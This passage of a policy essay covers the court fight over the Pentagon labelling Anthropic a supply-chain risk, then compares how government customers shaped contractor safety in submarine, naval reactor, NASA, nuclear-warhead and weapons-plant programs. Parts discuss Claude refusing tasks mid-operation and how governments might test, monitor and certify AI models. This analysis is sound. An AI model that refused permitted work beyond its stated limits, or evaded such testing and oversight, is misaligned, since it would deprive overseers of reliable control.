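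The majority found no retaliation because it concluded that the Pentagon had acted over Anthropic's refusal of an essential term, not its support for AI regulation. This does not fully address Lin's finding, which concerned Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations. The majority also held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Stanciuc reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) that the majority left the balancing of risks to the president and the secretary.

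The statutes' wording explains part of the split, since "any person" is broader than "an adversary". The judges also drew different conclusions from the same events. One of the refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Lin noted that Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. In a conversation with a software supplier, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

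Lin's account is convincing on sabotage, because the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a working system. But a model can refuse a task mid-operation because of its training, without anyone interfering, and the majority was right that a commander would have to plan for this. It is less clear why training that Anthropic describes openly should count as manipulation under a law about sabotage and malicious functions.

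Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had seen no evidence of malice by Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Krumins and Ligon's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), indicates that her dissent depended on the definition of a supply-chain risk. According to the summary, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition, but a "not" is probably missing, since a judge who believed that would have had little reason to dissent.

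On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. CCIA, a technology trade association, raised a similar concern in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Frazier argued in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat.

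The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that a rehearing was likely. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive. Together, the August and September rulings bar Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work on those systems, but Anthropic can still sell to other agencies and to contractors for other purposes.

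### The argument over a supplier's veto

The Pentagon's case rests on accountability, because voters can remove a president who misuses the military but cannot remove a company's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeals court. Joel Thayer of the institute said a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but may not embed its product in military systems and still keep "a private veto over lawful operations."

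This argument also has a practical side, because terms such as "mass surveillance" have unclear boundaries and officers may have to interpret them quickly. Michael told Lin's court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Still, a commander could reasonably object to having to call a supplier during an attack, even if the need rarely arose.

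Anthropic bases its case on its knowledge of the product. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from how Claude behaves, including its unusual failures, and not from doubts about the military's expertise. A manufacturer that knows a part will fail in the cold should be able to say so and refuse to sell it for winter use. Thiokol's engineers tried to do much the same with the O-rings, but the government did not yet have a way to penalize the company for it.

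This argument supports the limit on autonomous weapons better than the one on surveillance. Claude's unreliability is a technical problem, and Anthropic could lift the limit once Claude improved. Anthropic also had a technical worry about surveillance, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But its main objection was that the law had fallen behind the technology, and a more capable model would make that problem worse. A developer has no special authority on what surveillance law should be, but it has the same right as any company to refuse work it thinks is wrong.

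The two sides agree on more than their public exchange suggests. Anthropic accepts in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers and negotiate its terms, and Thayer accepts that a supplier may walk away. They still dispute whether the government may penalize a supplier beyond the lost contract. The Pentagon argued that ending its own contract would not remove Claude from products that other contractors had built with it. That is a real difficulty, but Lin noted that Michael's memo did not mention it and that ordinary procurement rules already cover subcontractors. She found no explanation of why those rules would not have been enough.

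### What other developers accepted

Hegseth's January order covered every contract for AI services, so OpenAI, Google and xAI would have had to accept an "any lawful use" term in any new Pentagon contract unless officials made an exception. Hegseth said other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, which suggests that they resisted less, although he was bargaining at the time. Lin's ruling does not set out these companies' contracts or show which safeguards Google and xAI kept.

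OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The two had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. His comment is weak evidence about how well the safeguard works, because he was describing a rival that had just taken Anthropic's place.

One possible compromise is for a developer to accept "any lawful use" in the contract and rely on technical safeguards, such as training or software that screens requests, to prevent the uses that worry it most. These safeguards could be stronger than Anthropic's contractual limits, which the company could not enforce. But they also carry a legal risk under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, because the majority treated Claude's built-in refusals as evidence that it was an unreliable supply. A lab that accepted the term and kept the refusals might later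 face the same designation, so cautious lawyers could advise removing them.

### Limits on use and decisions about testing and release

The dispute was about what a customer could do with a finished model. Lin's ruling contains no sign that the Pentagon asked Anthropic to skip a test, raise a risk threshold or release a model early. Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy came on the same day as Hegseth's ultimatum, but the ruling does not connect the two.

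Before the Pentagon installs a new Claude model, its staff and outside cloud providers run security tests and try the model on prompts that resemble real tasks. They compare its behavior with that of earlier models and with human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations. The Pentagon decides whether to approve the model, so it can reject a release into its own systems even when Anthropic thinks the model is ready.

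The arrangement leaves each side with only part of the evidence about safety. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and what its own tests found, but it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or even the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitoring software records. Only the Pentagon can see how the model performs in military use, so Anthropic will learn of repeated mistakes in some kind of intelligence work only if officials report them. These gaps weaken both the claim that the developer always knows best where its model is unreliable and the Pentagon's claim to judge alone.

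Use and training are also harder to separate than the contract language suggests. Özden, in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (2026), argues that to meet the Pentagon's demand, Anthropic would have had to create new Claude models willing to carry out mass domestic surveillance and operate autonomous weapons wherever these were legal, not just delete two clauses. Lin described the limits on Claude Gov as purely contractual, which suggests that the existing model might already have complied with some such requests. The D.C. Circuit's emphasis on trained restrictions favors Özden's reading. Either way, a customer that insists on a model without refusals is asking for a change to the training, and the developer would then need to repeat its safety tests.

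### The government's need for Mythos

On 7 April, while the Pentagon was in court defending its exclusion of Anthropic, the company announced Project Glasswing, which offered its new model Mythos for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. Lin cited news reports from about that time that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were starting to deploy it.

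Lin took this as further evidence that officials did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its software. It also shows that a supplier has leverage when the government cannot easily get its product elsewhere. The government called Anthropic a threat to national security in March, but by mid-April it was discussing how to use the company's most powerful model.

Anthropic's leverage had limits. The government kept defending the designation, and the appeals court upheld it five months after the White House meeting. Access to Mythos gave Anthropic an advantage only while its rivals had nothing similar, and OpenAI released Astra within five months. Being hard to replace does not by itself make a firm willing to refuse. Thiokol was NASA's only source of shuttle motors and gave way in half an hour, while Anthropic held out even though the Pentagon had other suppliers. Unlike Thiokol's rocket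 division, Anthropic had a large commercial business to rely on, and Lin's injunction protected much of that business from March onward.

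## When a government customer makes its contractors safer

The Pentagon used its buying power to try to remove Anthropic's limits on Claude. The US Navy, by contrast, has used its buying power to make shipyards and reactor builders follow stricter safety rules. The Navy's experience suggests that leverage over a supplier can improve safety, but only under conditions that many government customers don't meet.

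### The loss of USS Thresher

On 10 April 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the northeastern coast of the United States. All 129 people on board died. Nobody knows the exact cause, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), given to Congress, contains the Navy's best reconstruction. A pipe joint probably failed and let seawater into the engine room, where the crew could not reach the equipment that would have stopped it. Spray then short-circuited electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down. When the crew tried to surface by blowing compressed air into the ballast tanks, moisture in the air pipes froze and blocked them.

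The submarine *Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in a shipyard, workers checked 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the condition that the checks not delay the ship. They found that 14% were substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the ship's joints would have been bad, but the Navy sent *Thresher* to sea anyway. Investigators later found that records of the work were incomplete or missing, according to *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson. The Navy's own shipyard at Portsmouth was responsible, so the government had been no more careful than a hurried private contractor.

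### What SUBSAFE certification demands

The Navy created a submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, 54 days after the sinking and issued its requirements that December. The program covers only a submarine's ability to keep water out and to recover if water gets in. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Leveson argues that this narrow scope made such strict rules practical.

The Navy writes the SUBSAFE requirements into its contracts for design, construction, overhaul and spare parts. It also decides which companies may do the work and assigns a government supervisor to each. Every qualified yard has to meet the same rules, so a careful yard does not lose business to less careful competitors. A yard that wants the contract therefore has to be careful, whereas in the refusal model above, the contract's value discouraged a firm from objecting to something unsafe.

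Certification depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning facts about the work that someone else can verify. For a welded pipe, this includes proof that the yard used the right material, that the welder was qualified in that procedure, and that the finished weld passed its tests. The worker signs for the job, and the Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine. If the records are missing, the Navy will not certify the part, however good the work was. SUBSAFE does not use probabilistic risk estimates because usually nobody can verify them.

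Three separate offices share control. Program managers are responsible for cost, schedule and quality. A technical authority that does not answer to them sets the standards and approves any exceptions. A safety and quality assurance office audits the work and can challenge the other two. A program manager who is running late can choose only among designs that the technical authority has already accepted. When a submarine is ready for sea trials, the program manager presents the evidence to a senior officer with representatives of the other two offices present, and any of the three offices can halt the process until the problem is resolved.

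All three offices are independent of the schedule, but they belong to the Navy, which is the customer. The Navy made the safety office independent only in 1985, after ordering a review of the whole program. Sullivan testified that the reviews of that period found complacency, and that "standards were beginning to be seen as goals". The loss of the space shuttle Challenger added urgency. Until 1986 the auditors examined individual ships. They then began to audit every level of the organization, including headquarters, every two years. About four-fifths of a typical audit team comes from other submarine facilities, so the auditors know the work and bring lessons back to their own facilities.

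### How much the safety record proves

Sullivan counted 16 submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and Leveson counted 15, or about one every three years by either count. The Navy lost no certified submarines in SUBSAFE's first 50 years, according to Rear Admiral Orzalli, a former chairman of the program's oversight committee.

This comparison probably exaggerates SUBSAFE's effect. Twelve of the losses on Leveson's list came before 1945, when submarines were far more primitive. Of the later losses, USS Cochino sank after a battery fire in 1949 and USS Stickleback after a collision in 1958, so Thresher was the only postwar loss of the kind SUBSAFE is meant to prevent. The 2005 crash of USS San Francisco is better evidence. The submarine hit an underwater mountain head-on, which killed one sailor and badly damaged the bow, but the pressure hull did not flood, the emergency ballast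 system worked, and the submarine returned to port under its own power.

The Navy lost USS Scorpion and its 99 men in May 1968, but Scorpion was not SUBSAFE certified. The chief of naval operations had deferred its SUBSAFE inspections under Cold War pressure to shorten overhauls, and it sailed without the improved emergency ballast system. Stricter quality requirements had also made some critical parts scarce. Leveson thinks one of Scorpion's own torpedoes most likely exploded, and Sullivan testified that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss. The loss is therefore poor evidence of what certification can achieve. The deferred inspections, however, are good evidence that a government in a hurry will sometimes exempt itself from its own safety rules.

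### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, the office in charge of the Navy's nuclear propulsion, supervises its contractors even more closely. A private company, Fluor Marine Propulsion, operates its laboratories and related sites, which have over 8,000 staff. Mueller, Gang and Petit (2026), in *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report*, describe how Naval Reactors puts a field office at each facility. The government staff there check the contractor's compliance and report directly to headquarters, so headquarters doesn't depend on the contractor to learn of problems.

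The director serves for eight years, holds senior posts in both the Navy and the Energy Department, and is responsible for every stage of a reactor's life, from research to disposal. Bowman (2003), in *2003 Bowman Testimony House Committee on Science*, traced these powers to an executive order that President Reagan signed when Rickover retired and that Congress later wrote into law. The long term gives the director a personal reason to refuse shortcuts, since many of the resulting problems would appear before the term ended. The current director, Admiral William Houston, was in the first year of his term in May 2024, so he should serve through two presidential elections.

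Naval Reactors also tries to protect its contractors' technical judgment. Contractors send formal written recommendations after peer review, and they are supposed to base them on technical need, not on what headquarters would prefer. If nobody disagrees with a proposal, managers are expected to look for objections themselves. Marshall's managers did almost the reverse on the night before the Challenger launch. Naval Reactors has taught the Challenger case to its own people since 1996, and more than 5,000 of them had taken the training by 2003.

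This system differs from SUBSAFE in how it assigns responsibility for safety. In a joint study with the Navy, NASA (2003) found that Naval Reactors combines responsibility for running the program with responsibility for safety, and has built safety into its engineering so thoroughly that it doesn't need a separate safety office. The director cannot blame another office for an accident, but nobody outside the organization has the same power to stop its work. The main internal check is that a critical decision needs the agreement of the program manager and the technical managers for every affected system.

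By the end of 2024 the program had operated reactors for a combined total of over 7,600 years, according to Naval Reactors' *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025). An outside board examined the program in 2003 and reported that the program had never had a reactor accident. The record is impressive, but much of the evidence comes from Naval Reactors itself, which also sets and enforces the workplace safety rules at its own laboratories. The early program may also be hard to copy because of Rickover's personality. The Department of Energy's *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* says he was "widely despised within the Navy and the defense industry".

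### The Columbia board's comparison with NASA

NASA was also a technically ambitious government customer with private contractors it depended on, but it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its seven crew in February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had struck the shuttle during launch. Foam had hit shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compared NASA with SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors to find out why NASA's safety system had missed the danger.

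Much of the difference was in who controlled the requirements. In the Navy programs, technical authorities decided whether anyone could depart from a safety requirement. At NASA, the shuttle program controlled its own engineering and safety work, and the agency's safety offices relied on funding from the programs they were meant to check.

NASA had also given up much of its ability to judge its contractors. In 1996 it began to move shuttle operations to a single contractor. The contractor would oversee production and safety, and NASA would track its performance through reviews and statistics. NASA dropped tens of thousands of mandatory government inspections. Experienced engineers moved to other jobs, and the agency came to rely on the contractor to find and fix problems. By 2003 NASA still had a dominant customer's leverage but less of the knowledge needed to use it well.

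The board recommended an independent technical authority for NASA. Its chairman, Harold Gehman, told Congress that cost and schedule pressure would return within 18 months, and that engineers should not have to rely on top managers to rescue them then, SpaceNews reported. Leveson is less confident that structure alone can protect engineers from this pressure. She writes that SUBSAFE's separation of powers works only because top managers support it when program managers complain. The case of the Scorpion supports her view, because the chief of naval operations was able to set the requirements aside.

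The board's third model was the Aerospace Corporation, which reviews Air Force launches and has no schedule or budget of its own to protect. The board reported that 2.9% of launches under this system failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. The rockets and missions also differed, so the review can't explain the whole gap.

Independent review also failed in April 1999, when the Air Force lost an $800 million satellite. An engineer had entered −0.1992476 in the rocket's software instead of −1.992476. Aerospace was monitoring the project, and another company had a contract to verify the software independently. Both were independent of the schedule. But according to Leveson, the company verifying the software tested the intended value instead of the one in the flight software. Staff at the launch site noticed strange readings a week before launch, but nobody had the job of following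 them up.

### Sandia and the safety of nuclear warheads

In the Navy programs the government raised its contractors' standards, but at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, the contractor's engineers spent years trying to raise the government's. An AT&T subsidiary ran Sandia from 1949 to 1993 without profit or fee, so the military had no profit there to take away. AT&T did have other reasons to want the government's goodwill, including an antitrust suit.

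Sandia designed most of the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, including those meant to prevent an accidental explosion. In 1968, a senior Pentagon official required that new weapons have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident such as a fire or a plane crash. Sandia's engineers met this requirement by using an insulated barrier to keep stray electricity away from the detonators and a "strong link" switch that let power through only if it received a specific coded signal. They also included a "weak link", a part the warhead could not explode without, which would fail in a fire before the strong link did. Weapons with this system entered service in 1977.

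Many older bombs and missiles did not have it. The journalist Eric Schlosser describes in *Command and Control* (2013) how the Sandia engineer Robert Peurifoy read the reports of past accidents and concluded that these weapons were not safe enough. In 1974, at his urging, a Sandia vice president told the Atomic Energy Commission that the government should modify or retire them. Parts of the military resisted for years because refitting old weapons would take money from new ones and no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion. In September 1980 a B-52 bomber carrying nuclear weapons burned for hours on a North Dakota airfield, and the fire stayed away from the weapons largely because of the wind's direction.

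The military yielded only under outside pressure. In June 1990, after press reports about the danger, the defense secretary removed one older type of missile from bombers on alert. The House Armed Services Committee had asked a panel of three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, to review the stockpile. That December the panel called for modern electrical safety devices on every weapon. Peurifoy's warning had taken 16 years to gain that support.

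MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites the absence of any accidental nuclear detonation as a sign that the defense industry is surprisingly safe. Sandia's engineers deserve some of the credit, but the lack of a detonation had also made it easier for the military to put off their safety improvements. The older weapons may also have been safer than Peurifoy feared, since no accident ever fully tested them.

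### The conditions that made the difference

Four conditions help explain why leverage improved safety in some of these cases and not in others.

| | Submarine hulls | Space shuttle by 2003 | Older nuclear warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Strong inside the Navy | Moving from NASA to its contractor | Strong at Sandia |
| Who would suffer in an accident | The Navy's own crews | NASA's astronauts | Service members and nearby civilians |
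| Who could stop work on safety grounds | Technical and safety offices outside the program | Mainly the managers responsible for schedule | The military, which wanted the weapons ready for use |
| How people could recognize a failure | A bad part or missing record | Foam damage that managers had come to accept | A one-in-a-million risk that nobody could observe directly |

The table suggests that having people at risk isn't enough. NASA knew its astronauts and grieved for them, but still accepted the foam strikes. Expertise wasn't enough either, as Peurifoy's 16-year wait shows. The Navy had the skill to recognize a defect and gave someone who wasn't responsible for the schedule the power to act on it, though it adopted SUBSAFE only after 129 deaths. Three cases cannot prove that all four conditions are necessary.

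### Whether frontier AI meets them

The US government has little technical skill in frontier AI outside a few agencies such as CAISI and the National Security Agency. This gap showed in the Pentagon's risk memo on Anthropic, which was wrong about whether the company could disable Claude during an operation. A government engineer stationed at the company, as in a Naval Reactors field office, would probably have caught the mistake. The government could build this expertise through a nonprofit contractor, as it did with Sandia and the Aerospace Corporation, but the contractor's staff would need enough access to a lab's work to judge it for themselves.

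A government customer also suffers only some of the harm an AI model might cause. The Pentagon bears the consequences if Claude fails during a military operation, so it has good reason to demand reliability, but if criminals use a model to attack hospitals, most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the contract. Submarine designers and senior managers often go to sea on a new boat's trials, but no one at a lab or in a procurement office takes a comparable personal risk when a model goes on sale. Pressure from a government customer is therefore more likely to make a model more reliable in government work, or harder to steal, than to protect the wider public.

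Authority over safety is not clearly separate from other goals. The under secretary who negotiated the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic also wrote the assessment of how risky the company was, a combination of roles that SUBSAFE is designed to prevent. CAISI has some distance from the pressures of buying because it does not buy models for the military, but it tests them under voluntary agreements, so it is not an independent technical authority in the Navy's sense. At OpenAI, the leaders who make the final safety decision are also responsible for revenue and release dates.

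Measurement may be the hardest condition to meet. An inspector can test a pipe joint and reject it, but labs and governments have no agreed test that shows a model is safe. Thresholds based on deaths or dollars of damage describe a disaster, not a defect that an inspector could find beforehand. OpenAI's figure for how often Astra refused disallowed cyber requests is useful, but it depends on which requests the testers tried. AI is closer to Sandia's warheads than to submarines here, because people must judge a rare danger mostly from the design and from near misses, and a customer in a hurry can always point out that no disaster has happened yet.

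SUBSAFE does suggest the more modest approach of certifying a few things that someone can verify. A government customer could require signed records showing which tests a developer ran, on exactly which version of a model, and who approved any exceptions. It could also require evidence that the released version has the same safeguards as the tested one, since the 1999 satellite was lost through that kind of mismatch. These records would make it harder for a developer to quietly skip a test under pressure from a customer, though they would not show that the model was safe.

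The Navy's rules for later repairs would be harder to apply to AI. When workers open a certified part of a submarine, they document what they disturbed and restore that part to its certified condition. Further training can change a model's behavior in ways unrelated to the training's purpose, so a developer may have to repeat most of its tests. The developer would also have far less time. A yard spends about five years building a submarine before the Navy first certifies it, while OpenAI released Astra less than a month after its first warning about the model.

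## Who pays for accidents when the state is insurer and regulator

The Navy could stop a submarine from going to sea over a missing record. By contrast, the agency that hired private firms to run the US nuclear weapons plants set their production targets, supervised their safety and paid for most of the damage when something went wrong. This protection brought skilled companies into dangerous work, but it also left people living nearby dependent on an agency whose main job was to make weapons.

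### How protection changes a firm's care

An indemnity and an immunity both protect a company from the cost of lawsuits, but under an indemnity injured people can still sue and collect, and the government pays. An immunity, like the one Congress gave telephone companies that helped with surveillance, prevents them from winning anything.

Either one lowers s, the share of the harm a firm bears in the refusal model. Suppose a safeguard would cut the chance of a $20 billion disaster by one percentage point, which makes it worth $200 million to society. A firm that bore a tenth of the harm would gain by spending up to $20 million on the safeguard, while a fully protected firm would gain nothing by buying it.

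The weapons contractors also had most of their costs reimbursed. A contractor loses nothing by installing a safeguard if officials agree to pay for it, so the decision depends on the agency's priorities. Naval Reactors' contractors had similar financial protection, but their customer put reactor safety first and their record was far better. Indemnity alone therefore can't explain what went wrong at the weapons plants.

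### The Price-Anderson Act and its forerunners

The US government began promising to cover nuclear contractors' losses during the Second World War. DuPont agreed to build and run the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and the government agreed to cover its losses. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021) traces such promises from the wartime bomb project to the 1957 act. Brown wrote it for a group of energy contractors, who have an interest in keeping the indemnity.

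Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, mainly to help the new nuclear power industry. A government study that year estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage, while private insurers were willing to cover only $60 million. The act required power companies to buy that insurance and provided up to $500 million of government money beyond it. It also let the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which owned the weapons plants, promise to cover up to $500 million of accident claims against its own contractors, even if they had been grossly negligent.

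The AEC set the safety rules at these plants and also decided how many weapon parts they had to make. Congress eventually decided that one agency should not both promote and regulate commercial nuclear power, and in 1974 it moved reactor licensing to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But it left both production and safety at the weapons plants under the AEC's successors, the last of which is the Department of Energy. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988, later reported that the weapons complex had operated for nearly half a century without independent oversight.

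### Fires and leaks at Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats, about 16 miles from Denver, made the plutonium triggers for nuclear warheads. Dow Chemical ran it for the government from the early 1950s until 1975.

On 11 September 1957, scraps of plutonium caught fire in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves for handling material. The fire spread into the ventilation system and destroyed many of the filters that kept plutonium dust inside the building. The AEC told the public that no contamination of any consequence had escaped.

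A larger fire broke out on 11 May 1969. Firefighters used water despite the risk of a nuclear chain reaction and put the fire out before it broke through the roof. Neither Dow nor the AEC told the public how much plutonium was outside the fence. Local radiochemist Edward Martell and a colleague looked for it and found it in the soil. According to Rocky Flats Nuclear Guardianship, a campaign group, most people in the Denver area knew little about the plant until then.

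Much of the plutonium had come from leaking drums of contaminated oil rather than from either fire. Dow had stored thousands of these drums outdoors since 1958, and some had leaked for years. The AEC and Dow both had reasons to prevent fires, which stop production, but the leaks didn't slow the plant down, and the people they might harm did not know about them.

### The raid and the guilty plea

Rockwell International took over the plant in 1975. Environmental law was becoming stricter, but penalties at federal sites stayed small. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Fines Own A-Plant $47,500 for Toxic Waste* reported a penalty for leaking transformers and badly stored chemicals, the largest civil sanction any federal facility had received at the time. The government reimbursed the plant's costs, so taxpayers probably paid the fine.

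On 6 June 1989, agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raided Rocky Flats, a plant owned by the Energy Department and run by Rockwell. The Los Angeles Times' *Rockwell Sues U.S. Over Contract* (1989) reported that Rockwell sued the government that September, claiming that its contract required it to break hazardous-waste laws. Rockwell had a motive to make this claim because it feared criminal charges, but the claim was plausible, since the plant could not make triggers without making waste and lacked legal storage for some of it. The Energy Department replaced Rockwell with another contractor, EG&G, at the start of 1990.

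A grand jury spent more than two years on the case. By August 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993), the jurors wanted to indict five Rockwell managers, three Energy Department managers and both companies. They did not know that prosecutors had been negotiating a plea bargain with Rockwell for nine months. In its own report, Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992) accused the department and its contractors of running an "on-going criminal enterprise." No court tested that accusation against the department, because its managers never stood trial.

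Rockwell pleaded guilty in March 1992 to ten environmental crimes and agreed to pay $18.5 million. Justice Department officials called it the second-largest environmental fine the federal government had collected. Westword's *Trouble at Plutoniumville* reported that critics said the fine was smaller than the bonuses Rockwell had earned for running the plant. A House subcommittee also found the deal too lenient, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant*. After the government joined a whistleblower's lawsuit against Rockwell, the company tried to get out of the agreement, but an appeals court refused to let it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rockwell Loses Bid to Overturn Fine*.

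A contractor's bonuses matter more than the size of its fines. When the government indemnifies a contractor and reimburses its costs, the contractor can still gain or lose its fee, so the fee is the government's best way to reward care. At Rocky Flats, the Energy Department paid Rockwell performance bonuses in years when the company was committing environmental crimes.

### Who paid the residents

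Property owners near Rocky Flats sued Dow and Rockwell in 1990, claiming that plutonium had reduced their property values. In June 2008 a judge ordered the companies to pay nearly $1 billion to as many as 13,000 residents. Kirkland & Ellis' *Big Suits* (2008) noted that the Energy Department would be liable for the damages under its indemnity agreements.

In 2010, the Tenth Circuit appeals court threw out the award because the trial judge had misinformed the jury about what counted as property damage under Price-Anderson. Five years later, the same court let the residents rely on Colorado's nuisance law instead. The companies settled in May 2016 for $375 million. Rockwell's share was $244 million and Dow's was $131 million.

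Rockwell Automation, which inherited the case, said in *Rocky Flats Case Settled* (2016) that it expected the government to cover its obligations. Dow expected the same. The Associated Press (2016) reported that the department accepted liability for some claims but could not immediately say whether it would pay the full amount. Dow later told investors that the department had paid its whole share in January 2017.

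Taxpayers also paid for the site's cleanup, which took 16 years and cost $7 billion, according to Courthouse News. Rockwell's fine was about a quarter of one percent of that cost. The comparison is harsh on Rockwell, since even a law-abiding plutonium plant would have been expensive to dismantle, and chemical companies without federal indemnity also polluted heavily in those decades. Still, residents waited 26 years for a settlement, so the indemnity did less for them than its supporters might have hoped.

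### Hanford's secret release

In December 1949, the government deliberately released radioactive iodine from Hanford in an experiment called the Green Run. General Electric operated the plant by then. Workers normally let used uranium fuel cool for about three months before dissolving it to extract plutonium, which gave most of its radioactive iodine time to decay. This time they dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and did not filter the gas. The Air Force needed a plume to track so it could practice detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air.

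About 8,000 curies of iodine-131 drifted over towns and farms in the region, hundreds of times as much as escaped from Three Mile Island in 1979. Iodine-131 falls on pasture, passes into milk and collects in the thyroid, so small children are most at risk. Nobody warned the residents, who learned of the release in 1986, when the Energy Department published thousands of pages of documents under public pressure.

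Government officials planned the Green Run themselves, so the indemnity did not cause it. The government accepted a risk on behalf of people who could not object, and secrecy kept them from suing for nearly four decades. When residents sued over Hanford's emissions, the former operators argued that the government had authorized the emissions. The Department of Energy's *Other Major Litigation of Direct Interest to DOE* describes a petition to the Supreme Court on whether operators could be held strictly liable for such emissions, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. The court declined to hear the case, which left in place an appeals court's ruling against the operators.

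### What reviewers found and Congress changed

After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, a National Research Council committee examined the reactors that made material for American nuclear weapons. It reported in 1987 that the Energy Department relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety problems, partly because they knew more than its own staff. The government was owner, insurer and regulator, but it lacked the expertise to regulate. The National Research Council's *The Nuclear Weapons Complex* (1989) extended the inquiry to the other government-owned plants that contractors ran. It made recommendations on workers' health, pollution and modernizing the plants, and treated the problems as a matter of how the department managed the whole complex.

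GAO's *DOE's Management and Oversight of the Nuclear Weapons Complex* (1990) estimated that fixing the complex's safety and environmental problems could cost $155 billion, and criticized the department for having no strategy for dealing with its long-standing emphasis on production. *Complex Cleanup* (1991), by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science, reported widespread contamination of soil and water and possible effects on public health. It blamed basic problems in the department's organization for its failure to put health at the center of the cleanup.

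In 1988, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members examine nuclear weapons plants and send recommendations to the energy secretary. The secretary must answer in public but can reject the advice, and the board cannot fine a contractor or close a plant. The board gave the public an independent source of information about safety, but the Energy Department, which was responsible for production, still made the decisions.

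Congress also renewed Price-Anderson and added civil penalties of up to $100,000 a day for contractors that broke nuclear safety rules. It exempted several laboratory operators, including the AT&T subsidiary that ran Sandia. The penalties exposed the other contractors to losses that the indemnity didn't cover. But the Energy Department itself decided when to impose them and didn't begin enforcing them until the mid-1990s.

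These reforms left the department's internal safety staff weak. In 1993, OTA's *Hazards Ahead* found that the department's environment, safety and health office had too few qualified people in the field to monitor contractors and no direct authority to enforce departmental orders on worker safety.

It is hard to tell how much the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board improved safety. *DNFSB*, the Library of Congress' history of the board's first 20 years, says the board's work shifted toward storing surplus material and dismantling weapons after production ended in 1992. The plants' production targets ended soon after the board began reviewing them, and either change could have made the plants safer.

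### Statistical evidence from public utilities

Rocky Flats may have been an unusually bad case. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) tested whether regulators generally treat government bodies more gently than private firms that provide the same services. For the Clean Air Act, it used records from 2000 to 2011 on 3,102 power plants (11% government-owned) and 1,009 hospitals (18%). For the Safe Drinking Water Act, it used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people (about 89% government-owned). It adjusted for differences such as facility size, past violations, local income and state.

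| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking any Clean Air Act rule | About 9% more often | Yes |
| Serious Clean Air Act violations | About 20% more often | Yes |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment after an air violation | Almost no difference | No |
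| A fine after an air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The evidence on violations is stronger than the evidence on leniency, because only one of the three penalty tests gave a clear result. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large air polluter, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

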